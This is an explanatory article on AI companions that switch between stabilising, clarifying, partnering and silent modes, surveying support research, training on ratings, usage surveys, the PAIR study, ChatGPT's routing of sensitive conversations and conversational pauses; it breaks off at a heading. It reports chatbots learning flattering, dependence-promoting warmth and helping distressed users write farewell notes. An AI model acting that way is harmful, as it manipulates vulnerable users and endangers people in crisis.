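# AI companions that adapt to their users, and the risk of manipulation

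## What are relational modes, and why adapt them?

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for company or emotional support. Some apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose, but a person who confides in a general assistant such as ChatGPT is also using it as a companion. Most of these systems now run on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, and they can change how they relate to a person during a conversation. They may soothe the person, then ask questions, and later help draft a plan. A system's relational mode is the stance it takes toward a person at a given moment. Changing modes at the right time can make support more useful. But a system that can read people and adjust to them can also use that ability to manipulate them, which roughly means influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

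Suppose a student writes to a companion, "I failed the exam and can't face my parents." At least four replies would make sense.

A stabilising answer focuses on the student's distress and offers no view on the exam or the parents. It might acknowledge that this is a miserable evening, point out that nothing needs deciding tonight, and suggest a few slow breaths. The aim is to calm the student enough to think.

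In a clarifying answer, the system asks what the student means by "can't face." The student may fear a parent's anger, feel ashamed about the money the family spent on fees, or be hinting at something dangerous. The questions help the student understand the situation better and give the system information it would otherwise have to guess.

In partnering mode, the system works on a task with the student. It might look up the rules for resitting the exam, or help draft the first two sentences of the conversation with the parents. This answer suits someone who is ready to act and would like company while doing it.

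Staying silent includes pausing, not replying and not making contact. Ignoring this message would be cruel, so here silence means that the companion acknowledges it briefly, then waits for the student to write again. It doesn't send a message the next morning to ask how the call went. This leaves the student room to think or to ring a friend.

### Other ways of dividing the ground

These four modes are a working division, not an established taxonomy. The nearest published scheme comes from research on emotional-support software. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) divided a supportive conversation into exploration, comforting and action. They adapted these stages from the psychologist Clara Hill's exploration, insight and action. They dropped insight because it usually means reinterpreting a person's behaviour and feelings, which they considered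 difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. The stages usually follow this order, but supporters may depart from it as the person's needs require.

Liu and colleagues also explain that a supporter who suggests a relaxing walk before finding out what has happened may give offence or do harm, while one who only comforts, and never helps the person toward any change, may leave them feeling no better. Few people do this well by instinct. Of 5,449 crowdworkers who applied to play the supporter, 425 passed the training. Help-seekers rated these supporters' messages at 4.03 out of 5 in the opening phase of the conversations and 4.44 in the last. The researchers screened the conversations partly on whether distress had fallen, so the collection provides examples of good support but can't be used to estimate how often support works.

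*ESC-Skills* (2026) replaces the eight support strategies of the 2021 scheme with 17 types of action and pairs each action with the emotional state of the person receiving it. This yields 258 recurring patterns, each in effect a rule about what to do for someone in a given state. But the conversations it draws on are still largely the 2021 ones, which, according to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), do not capture real-world situations or the full range of counselling strategies.

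*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader scheme. It proposes AI agents that focus mainly on a person's changing state, whereas most agents aim to complete a task. It lists eight roles that such an agent might take: tool, coach, mediator, caregiver, companion, intimate partner, advocate and guardian. A role describes a relationship that may last for months, while a mode may last for one reply, so an agent in the caregiver role could use all four modes in an afternoon. The table below roughly matches the roles to the modes.

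| Mode | Nearest stage in Liu and colleagues | Nearest roles in Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | Comforting | Companion, caregiver |
| Clarifying | Exploration | Mediator |
| Partnering | Action | Tool, coach, advocate |
| Staying silent | None | None |

The match with the 2021 scheme is loose in two places. First, the scheme normally begins with exploration, while stabilising by definition comes before anything else, so the two would handle the opening minute with a panicking student differently. Second, the scheme has no counterpart to silence. The 2021 researchers discarded conversations with fewer than 16 utterances and set a minimum average length for the supporter's messages, so a model trained on their dataset will have very few examples of restraint to learn from. Ding and colleagues list "no intervention" among the policies evaluators should compare, but as a choice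 open to any agent, not as a role.

Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, classifies these relationships by what the user is replacing with AI, and describes the three categories in the title as ideal types that real use moves between. Anthropic found such movement in data from its assistant Claude. Longer coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else (*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, 2025). This is a good reason to describe stances moment by moment, since a label fixed at the start of a conversation may be wrong by the end.

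### Fitting the help to the need

The case for changing modes rests on older research about support between people. *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, a 1985 review by the psychologists Sheldon Cohen and Thomas Wills, examined whether social support protects people from the effects of stress. It found evidence of protection in studies that measured whether people felt they could call on help that met the needs the stress had created. Belonging to a larger social network seemed to do people good whether or not they were under stress. In 1990 Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell developed the idea that support should fit the need into a more specific hypothesis, called optimal matching. They argued that emotional support should help most when people can do nothing about an event, and that practical help and information should do more when people can still change the outcome.

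The student's message contains both kinds of trouble. The exam is over and advice will not change the mark, so comfort fits. The conversation with the parents has not happened yet, so a plan may help. On the matching view, a companion that only reassured or only planned would address half of the message.

It is less certain how far this applies to machines. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Dyads to Groups* that theories of human support groups do not transfer directly to AI, because AI agents differ from human supporters in identity and motivation. Their three experiments suggest that the kind of support still matters. Participants received support from one AI agent or a group, and the mix of emotion-focused and information-focused agents affected how effective they judged the support to be, while the number of agents made little difference. Because the outcome was the participants'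 own judgement, the experiments don't show whether they coped any better afterwards.

### From ELIZA to language models

The idea of a program that attends to a person's troubles dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and returned a stock phrase or a rearranged version of what the user had typed. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so if a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. In present terms, ELIZA had one mode, a superficial version of clarifying, and kept no model of the user. People confided in it anyway, which disturbed Weizenbaum.

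In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard defined relational agents as systems designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with users. They tested one in a month-long trial in which 101 people were asked to talk to an exercise adviser every day. Users liked and trusted the version with relationship-building skills more than an otherwise equivalent version without them, and they were keener to keep using it after the trial.

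Those earlier systems followed scripts. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that ELIZA's scripted patterns made its limits easy to detect, and that the limits of language models are less visible because these models can hold long, open-ended conversations that adapt to a user's history.

### Three kinds of personalisation

"Adapting to the user" can mean several things, and they carry different risks.

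A system can respond to a person's present state. If the student types in short, broken sentences at midnight, it may reply more gently than it would to the same news in a calm paragraph at noon. The system needs no record of the person to do this, but it must judge that state correctly, and a few lines of text are weak evidence of how someone feels.

The companion can also draw on stored memory. The service keeps earlier conversations or a profile, retrieves the parts that look relevant and adds them to the text the model receives with the new message. The added text might include, for example, that the student has a sister who helped last time. Ding and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement in systems that run on a company's servers, and note that the system rebuilds its picture of the person for each request from whatever the service retrieves. An old or mistaken entry can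 therefore be retrieved repeatedly, so they want users to be able to inspect and correct what a system holds about them.

The last kind is learning from feedback, where the person's reaction changes what the system does next time. If the student gives a thumbs-up to a reassuring reply, or stays longer after one, the system becomes more likely to reassure. Ding and colleagues warn that such a system can treat a passing state as a lasting preference, and can learn behaviour that promotes dependence.

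People can also tell the system how to behave. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes and found that 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them. More than half had customised nothing, so their chatbot starts with whatever manner the developer's training produced.

### How training on ratings works

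A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't give it a consistent way of relating to users. Developers train this in afterwards, largely with human judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the standard version, raters read two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.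 Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because a model trained on the score alone can start producing strange text that happens to score well.

The score is the reward, and it can come from users' thumbs-up clicks as well as from paid raters. One person's click then helps shape the model that everyone uses, whereas a stored memory affects only the person it concerns.

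A rater who compares two replies to the student sees only one exchange. If the rater prefers the warm reply to the probing question, the model is rewarded for warmth, and the procedure doesn't record whether the student ever spoke to the parents. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out more generally that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, but people then use them over long periods.

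### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary a good deal, mostly with the wording of the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Ten per cent said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Use for emotional support is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

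*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of autumn 2025, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Other reports, which Kirk and colleagues cite, put AI companionship among American teenagers as high as 70%. The figures are so far apart that they must measure different things.

Rainie and Husser put the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but they define the category broadly. Of the people in it, 32% had used AI to discuss feelings in the past six months and 20% had turned to it out of loneliness, or roughly 9% and 5% of online adults, which is close to the narrower Pew figures. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults about their AI use before a trial of relationship-seeking AI. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional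 support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily.

According to the surveys, most of this happens on general assistants. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% in the British survey, against 5% for AI designed for companionship. When Rainie and Husser asked their social and emotional users which chatbot they used most for any purpose, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. Such conversations are a small part of the assistants' traffic. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional or personal in mid-2025, and companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5%. Those are shares of conversations, so a much larger share of people could still have such a conversation now and then.

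People's own descriptions of how they relate to AI are also an unreliable guide. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) found in workshops with 22 researchers that the way people described their relation to an AI system often differed from the way they dealt with it. The American survey, reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, shows a similar inconsistency. All 1,000 respondents had qualified as social or emotional users, yet 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, but 31% said yes when a separate question asked whether they considered their chatbot a friend.

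## How does a companion choose which mode to use?

A companion estimates how the person is doing and what they need, picks a mode, writes the reply, stores what it has learned, and adjusts when the person reacts. In a general assistant, one language model reads the conversation and writes an answer, so these five steps have no clear boundaries and the choice of mode is implicit in the wording. Research systems often separate the steps, which makes it easier to see where a choice went wrong.

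### From message to reply

For the student who has failed an exam and can't face their parents, an estimate of their state might cover how upset they are, what they are upset about, and how much control they feel they have. That estimate doesn't determine what the student needs, because one student may want to be heard while another who is just as upset wants a plan before the weekend.

Designers can write a rule for choosing the mode, such as stabilising first if distress is high. They can also train a model to predict what a good supporter would do, or rely on the tendencies a language model acquired in its general training. If the system selects stabilising, it might then instruct the model to acknowledge the student's fear and leave out advice.

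Afterwards the system may store a note, for example that the student dreads their father's reaction more than their mother's. If the student writes back "please stop telling me to breathe," the system can change its next message and update the note so that next week's conversation starts differently. The developer may use such reactions to retrain the model for everyone, although learning from approval has its own problems.

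An early mistake affects everything after it. If the system misreads mild irritation as despair, it may write an excellent stabilising reply for someone who doesn't need it, and then store a note that the person is fragile.

### Strategy labels

Researchers who build emotional-support models usually work with finer labels than the four modes. The 2021 dataset by Liu and colleagues uses eight: asking questions, restating what the person said, reflecting their feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and a catch-all. Reflecting feelings and reassuring are mostly stabilising, while questions and restatements are clarifying. Suggestions and information belong to partnering. Self-disclosure is awkward for a machine because it has to invent the experiences it shares, such as having also failed an exam.

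Researchers put each label in the training text just before the words it describes. By imitating this text, the model learns to write a label first and then a passage that fits it.

Most of this work assumed one strategy per message, but people often use several. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.7% of the 15,325 supporters' messages in the 2021 dataset combined two or more strategies. In one, the supporter talks about their own struggles, reassures the other person and then asks a question. A reply to the student could also combine strategies: "That sounds like a horrible evening. Which of them are you most worried about telling?"

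Zhu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model to write such messages in two ways. One version produces all the labels and passages at once. The other writes one label and its passage, then either stops or adds another, up to a limit of three. Both versions were also trained to reason before replying. They first write out the estimate, which covers the person's situation, how the person interprets it, and the emotion that results, and then the choice, which is a plan for support.

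With that reasoning and some reinforcement learning, the stepwise version chose exactly the same strategies as the human supporter 33.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a model limited to one strategy. These figures may understate how often the models chose well, because the human supporter's choice was only one of several that might have worked. The trained models still combined strategies less often than people did, in about 8% of messages compared with 18.9% in the same test.

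To test whether mixing strategies helps, the researchers had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, play a distressed person in 130 conversations and judge after each turn how far the distress had eased. The single-strategy model reached the required level of relief within ten turns in 18 conversations. The two basic multi-strategy versions did so in 23 and 21, only slightly more. The best version, which added reasoning and reinforcement learning, succeeded in 52. But the single-strategy model had neither addition, so most of that gain may not come from combining strategies.

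Another difficulty is that a strategy may take several turns to show its effect. A question that feels intrusive now may be the reason a plan works later. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating how a conversation might continue. One language model plays the person seeking help, another plays the supporter, and a third scores the supporter's replies. The program tries different strategies, simulates up to three further exchanges after each, and uses the later scores to help rate the choice that led to them. The supporter model then learns to prefer strategies that scored well in the simulations.

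### How models compare with people

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that compares how people and language models reply to someone seeking support. It uses 280 conversations from the 2021 dataset, each cut off where the person seeking help had revealed distress or conflict or asked for help. It adds 20 in which a model had rewritten that person's messages to be hostile or resistant. For each conversation, three people and a range of models wrote the supporter's next message. Raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them.

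In comparisons between a person and a model, raters preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The researchers also turned pairwise judgements into a ranking, using the same formula that turns raters' choices into a reward during training. Eight models, led by GPT-5, ranked above the best human replies, and eight ranked below.

The differences in strategy are more relevant to choosing a mode. *HEART* labelled every reply using a list of 15 strategies, which separates, for instance, validating an emotion from saying that others feel the same. Models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people spread their replies more evenly across the list. In the hostile conversations, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, whereas models tended to keep reassuring and problem-solving. The models' advantage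 over the average person also disappeared in these conversations, but there were only 20 of them, so the evidence is at most suggestive.

Other language models also judged the replies, and they agreed with human raters on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%). On ambiguous cases agreement fell to 61.3%, and where they disagreed, the model judges were more likely to favour warm but generic replies. Many developers now use language models to score replies during training. If the scoring model favours generic warmth, the trained model will probably learn to stabilise by default.

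The benchmark is seriously limited as a test of mode choice because the researchers told the models to respond as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings, and write one to three sentences. Those instructions settle much of the choice in advance and may explain part of the models' narrow range. The raters were also onlookers judging how a reply sounded, so their preferences don't show whether it would have helped. There is also reason to be cautious about the ranking, because the write-up gives conflicting numbers of models and raters, and the second-place model belongs to Hippocratic AI, a company whose researchers worked on the benchmark.

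### PAIR, a companion with separate steps

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a companion called PAIR that performs all five steps separately, then studied people using it in daily life.

A PAIR session starts when the person describes something that has happened, by typing or speaking. A small model first checks whether the account has one emotional thread or several. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimates the person's state, following one of two sets of reasoning instructions depending on the result of that check. The estimate has three ratings from 1 to 9: valence (how pleasant the person feels), arousal (how worked up they are) and dominance (how much in control they feel). It also covers how intense the emotion is, how controllable the situation is, and where the person stands in time relative to the event.

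PAIR then selects one of four families of strategy, mainly by intensity and controllability, with timing and personal context narrowing the choice. The families come from the psychologist James Gross's account of how people regulate emotion:

- Situation modification changes the circumstances, for example by starting with the easiest part of a stalled task.
- Attentional deployment moves attention elsewhere, such as to a snack or a short break.
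- Cognitive change offers another way to see the event.
- Response modulation works on the reaction itself, for example through slow breathing.

Controllability matters here in the same way as in Cutrona and Russell's matching hypothesis. The student can't change the exam result, which suggests cognitive change or response modulation, but can still influence the upcoming conversation, which suggests situation modification.

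PAIR's conversations follow the 2021 scheme's order of exploration, comforting and action. PAIR asks about the circumstances, acknowledges the feeling and then offers its suggestion, aiming to finish in about ten turns. Each evening another model summarizes the day in a note of at most 150 words. The note records recurring worries, any corrections the person made, how earlier suggestions turned out, and where PAIR's estimates regularly differed from the person's own ratings. PAIR reads this note in later sessions.

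### Two weeks with PAIR

Quan and colleagues recruited 24 adults, of whom 19 completed the 14-day study. They were 18 to 33 years old, mostly familiar with AI, and not in psychological or psychiatric treatment. They received up to $80 each. Together they completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day per person, and a typical session lasted under three minutes. Participants rated their own state before and after each conversation. They gave the first rating before PAIR showed any interpretation, so the system could not influence it.

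| What PAIR estimated | Correlation with self-rating, before | Average error, before | Correlation with self-rating, after | Average error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.67 | 1.2 points | 0.61 | 1.1 points |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.3 points | 0.50 | 1.2 points |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.7 points | 0.18 | 2.0 points |

PAIR was fairly good at estimating whether people felt good or bad, reasonable at estimating how much control they felt, and poor at estimating how worked up they were. Eight participants described times when it got the emotion roughly right but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." PAIR worked only from text. When people spoke, it transcribed their speech and discarded the tone of voice.

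This weakness affects which strategy PAIR chooses, since intensity is one of its two main criteria. After the conversation, PAIR also rated people an average of 1.1 points calmer than they rated themselves. A system that used estimates with this bias to decide whether stabilising had worked would tend to stop too early.

Participants couldn't have corrected for this by noticing that PAIR had misread them. They rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings were almost unrelated to how accurate its estimates were. They said they felt understood when PAIR asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their feelings. Good clarifying may well give that impression even when the estimate is wrong.

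People's moods improved by about half a point in valence, on average, after a conversation. Those who started anxious gained 1.9 points and became a little calmer. Those who started dejected gained 1.2 and became more energised. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much. People who report feeling terrible tend to feel somewhat less terrible the next time they report, and putting the event into words may help even without a reply. Quan and colleagues suggest a comparison with unguided journaling.

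#### Did the choice of strategy matter?

The average gain in valence ranged from 0.37 points for attentional deployment to 0.67 for situation modification, but the researchers detected no reliable difference among the four families (p = .897). Ratings of helpfulness, feasibility and willingness to act didn't differ detectably either.

The similar results for the four families of strategies don't show whether the choice of strategy matters. PAIR used each family in the situations that seemed to call for it. If it chose perfectly every time, the families could do about equally well because each would be handling the cases that suited it. The results could look just as similar if all four were interchangeable and the selection rule did nothing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to assign strategies at random in some sessions and compare the results with those from PAIR's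 own choices. Even then, 19 people might be too few to reveal a modest difference.

#### Wanting to be heard and getting advice

The clearest mismatches were between the kind of help participants wanted and the kind PAIR gave. One participant said "sometimes you just want something to listen to you," and at those times solutions could be too much for her. Another preferred the earlier part of the conversation to the advice that followed. Some wanted only to hear that things would be all right, while one sometimes wanted PAIR to push her a little.

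PAIR's design made this kind of mistake likely. It inferred what people needed from how they felt and how much control they had over the situation, and its conversations moved toward action within a set number of turns. A person with a controllable problem and moderate distress looks like someone who needs a plan, even if they only want to complain briefly about a colleague. Quan and colleagues recommend that a companion ask what kind of support the person wants when this is unclear, check that they are ready for advice before offering it, and go back to listening if they decline.

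Of 44 evening answers about earlier suggestions, 24 were from people who had tried one with a good result, and eight were from people who hadn't tried it. Whether a suggestion fit into the person's day mattered a great deal. One participant could take a minute for herself but had no time for a walk, and another couldn't buy a matcha at five in the morning.

#### Corrections that did not last

Participants could correct PAIR whenever they gave its understanding a low score. Most corrections were about the emotion, the situation or something PAIR had misremembered, and six were about the kind of support. Six participants said PAIR incorporated their feedback. After one complained that it exaggerated her feelings, it began to use calmer language. But nine described corrections that didn't persist, or said they had eventually stopped correcting it. PAIR continued to treat one participant's three-day-old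 event as current even after the participant corrected it.

PAIR's design suggests some reasons. A 150-word note has little room for a correction after covering worries, estimates and the results of earlier advice. PAIR also wrote the note only in the evening, which may be why, at a later check-in, it had lost track of a presentation one participant had discussed with it earlier that day. It kept the interview from the first day, however, and one participant felt it relied on that interview too heavily and treated occasional activities as habits.

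People also adapted to PAIR. Nine of the 19 changed how they wrote, for instance by softening their wording so that PAIR wouldn't overreact or by naming the emotion outright. Over the two weeks, messages became shorter and helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7. Part of that rise may come from users learning how to get a good answer, and one participant said she couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had.

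The study can't show how often people would use PAIR without payment and scheduled check-ins, or whether the short lifts in mood had any cumulative effect over months. It also provides little evidence about older people, people in treatment or people in crisis.

### Rules that include doing nothing

Health researchers faced a related problem before language models, when they began sending support through phones. They developed just-in-time adaptive interventions, which aim to give the right amount of help when a person needs it and can use it. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues described the components in 2018. Designers set the decision points, which are the times when the system selects an option, and list the available options, which include providing nothing. They also choose the information the system will use and write decision rules that connect that information to an option.

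An app for exam stress might check at 8 p.m. each day whether to send a message. If the student's latest stress rating is 7 or more out of 10 and the phone's calendar shows no event, it offers a breathing exercise. Otherwise it sends nothing. The designers include this option because an unneeded message uses up attention and makes people more likely to ignore the next one.

A companion that answers messages usually has to reply, so its closest option to doing nothing is a short acknowledgement without advice. Its designers also have to decide how long it should wait and when it should make contact at all.

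Quan and colleagues cite this line of research, but PAIR had no such option. It assigned one of the four strategy families in all 1,093 sessions. In 38% of sessions, people arrived in a good mood, with a valence rating of 7 or above, and their ratings fell by about 0.1 points on average. People near the top of a scale have little room to rise, so the advice may have done no harm. Still, a rule that let PAIR say "sounds like a good day" and stop there might have served them just as well and taken less of their time.

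### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried making a much coarser choice at a far larger scale. ChatGPT already had a router, a component that decides which of several models answers a message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. These models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in the company's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. The router would switch models regardless of which one the user had picked.

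By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics." The technology news site The Decoder noted that this was broader than the acute distress in the original announcement. A student upset about an exam might now qualify. Some users were angry to find their conversations switched.

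In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would instead send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, if the user had selected automatic routing or a model without extended reasoning. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company also retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward professional care. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what the company wanted.

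The 2025 arrangement can't still be running in its original form, because the GPT-5 models named in those announcements left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company's fullest recent account, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), doesn't mention routing. It describes training the model itself to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently self-harm and harm to others. It is unclear whether a router still switches models when someone is upset, but OpenAI clearly relies heavily on the model that answers to recognise distress.

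In OpenAI's own tests on difficult long conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

Independent tests suggest that chatbots are particularly likely to miss a user's distress when the user also asks for help with a task. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with requests such as writing farewell notes even when the user's distress was apparent, in effect staying in the partnering mode when the user needed stabilising.

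### When to ask and when to act

A companion that is unsure what someone wants can ask, but questions delay help and can be tiresome for a person who is already upset. A small invented example shows this tradeoff.

Suppose a reply in the right mode scores 1 and a reply in the wrong mode scores 0. Asking first subtracts 0.2 from the score, but the answer always reveals the right mode, so asking scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the companion is 50% confident that the student wants comfort, comforting straight away scores 0.5 on average, so the companion should ask. At 90% confidence, comforting straight away scores 0.9 on average, so the companion should do that instead.

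More generally, if *p* is the chance that the best guess is right and *c* is the penalty for asking, the companion should ask whenever *p* is less than 1 − *c*. In this example, the threshold is 80%.

The answer changes when mistakes do harm or when questions are more of a burden:

| Situation | Act now | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% confident, wrong mode scores 0, asking costs 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Ask |
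| 90% confident, wrong mode scores 0, asking costs 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Act |
| 90% confident, wrong mode scores −2, asking costs 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 60% confident, wrong mode scores 0, asking costs 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Act |

The third case might be a person who wants help with a letter that could be a farewell note. Even if the companion is 90% confident that the letter is harmless, it is worth asking. The fourth might be someone in the middle of a panic attack. Asking what sort of support they would prefer gives them one more thing to deal with.

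All of this assumes the system's confidence is accurate. If it reports 90% but is right only 70% of the time, acting really scores 0.7 and asking would have been better. PAIR's results on arousal show how easily this could happen, because a system may estimate one part of a person's state well and another badly. People's answers are imperfect evidence too, since a student who wants comfort may ask for a plan because asking for comfort feels childish.

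### What the score measures

In the example, the right mode scores 1 by assumption. A real system needs a way to tell which mode was right, and researchers have used quite different measures.

In the reinforcement learning that Zhu and colleagues used, the model received a higher reward the closer its sequence of strategies came to that of the human supporter, a trained crowdworker. Yet when *HEART* included the original replies from the same dataset in its comparisons, they ranked below those of every model. This makes the supporters' strategies a doubtful standard for a model to aim at, though it doesn't prove that the strategies were wrong, since a supporter can choose a sensible strategy and word it badly.

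Zou and colleagues instead had a language model mark each reply from 0 to 5 on empathy, quality of information, human-like naturalness and how well the strategy worked. The strategy mark counts twice as much as each of the others. The marks all come from simulated conversations, so a strategy can score well without having made any real person feel better.

The ranking of systems can also change with the measure used. GPT-5 ranked first in HEART, where judges compared single short replies. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the supporter in their simulated conversations, it didn't reach the required level of relief in any of them, although their prompts made it label and build its replies in an unusual way. Their own stepwise method succeeded in 52 conversations with the simulated person, compared with 45 for their method that wrote everything in one go, but human annotators who read complete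 conversations preferred the second method.

Even the user's own rating depends on when they give it. One participant in the study by Quan and colleagues described PAIR's replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear," but later doubted the behaviour PAIR had endorsed. A rating at the end of the session would have counted those replies as a success. Reassurance may be the best choice if the student's companion is scored on a thumbs-up tonight, but helping with the first two sentences may do better if the score depends on whether the student has talked to the parents by the end of the week.

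## When should a companion pause, stay silent or not make contact?

Silence is hard to score because it leaves users no reply to rate. A companion can pause for a few seconds before it answers, leave a message unanswered, or not start a conversation. With the student who failed the exam, it might pause after "can't face my parents," leave "ok, going to bed" unanswered, and send nothing the next morning.

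### Why silence is difficult for a chatbot

A chat program runs its language model whenever a message arrives, and the model has been trained to reply. To create a pause, developers have to delay the reply with a timer, and the user may think the app has frozen. To let the model leave a message unanswered, they have to give it an output that means "send nothing" and teach it when to use that output.

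An ordinary chatbot never makes contact first, because it doesn't run between messages. If developers add a timer that runs the chatbot's model while the user is away, the model gets a new chance to write every few minutes or hours. One bad decision among hundreds is then enough to produce an unwanted message.

Voice systems have the same trouble with pauses. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) tested six real-time voice systems on moments from recorded conversations when a speaker paused and the listener stayed quiet. The four hosted setups, which used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, stayed silent at no more than 2% of these pauses. Some seemed to wait only because they were slow, and began talking after the speaker had resumed. The test requested a response as soon as a detector registered that speech had stopped, so a different detector might produce better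 results. Two models that can listen and speak at once, PersonaPlex and Moshi, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses. But Moshi also produced no words at 19% of the points where it should have answered, so its silences don't necessarily reflect good judgement.

Some speech models also handle longer silences badly. In a test in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026), they started talking again during 100 seconds of silence from the user. They mostly repeated themselves, continued their old answer or replied to things the user had never said. Check-ins on the user made up at most 22% of any model's remarks.

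Training a model to hold back can make it stay silent when it should speak. The models that *When2Speak* (2026) trained for group conversations spoke out of turn less than 1% of the time, but missed 74–79% of the turns where they should have spoken. OpenAI also taught ChatGPT to decide when to stay quiet in group chats, where people could mention it by name to get an answer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the company began winding the feature down in July 2026 to simplify the product.

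### How long counsellors pause

In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how counsellors use pauses and then built a chatbot that imitates those pauses. They took ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling, each 20 to 60 minutes long, and coded 289 moments by what the speaker had just said and how long the listener waited. They sorted these into five strategies, one of which is not to pause.

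| Strategy | When the listener uses it | Typical pause | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | Someone shares a feeling or hints that they want advice | 1–2 seconds, partway through the reply | 21.5% |
| Facilitative silence | Someone is vague, contradicts themselves or trails off | 2–3 seconds | 31.5% |
| Empathic silence | Someone is absorbed in an emotion or voices a rigid, hopeless belief | 2–15 seconds | 16.0% |
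| Holding space | Someone keeps returning to something intensely painful | 3–16 seconds | 2.1% |
| Immediate response | Someone asks directly for information or advice | None | 29.1% |

The evidence is weakest for the longest pauses. Holding space accounts for only about six of the 289 instances, and five of those came from a single video.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It classified each message, chose a strategy and waited for the time set for that strategy, while a status line displayed text such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly." Two researchers later reviewed its 426 choices and agreed with 86.2% of them. Although the chatbot was designed around silence, it sent a message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue" if the user typed nothing for 60 seconds.

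### Where adaptive pauses helped

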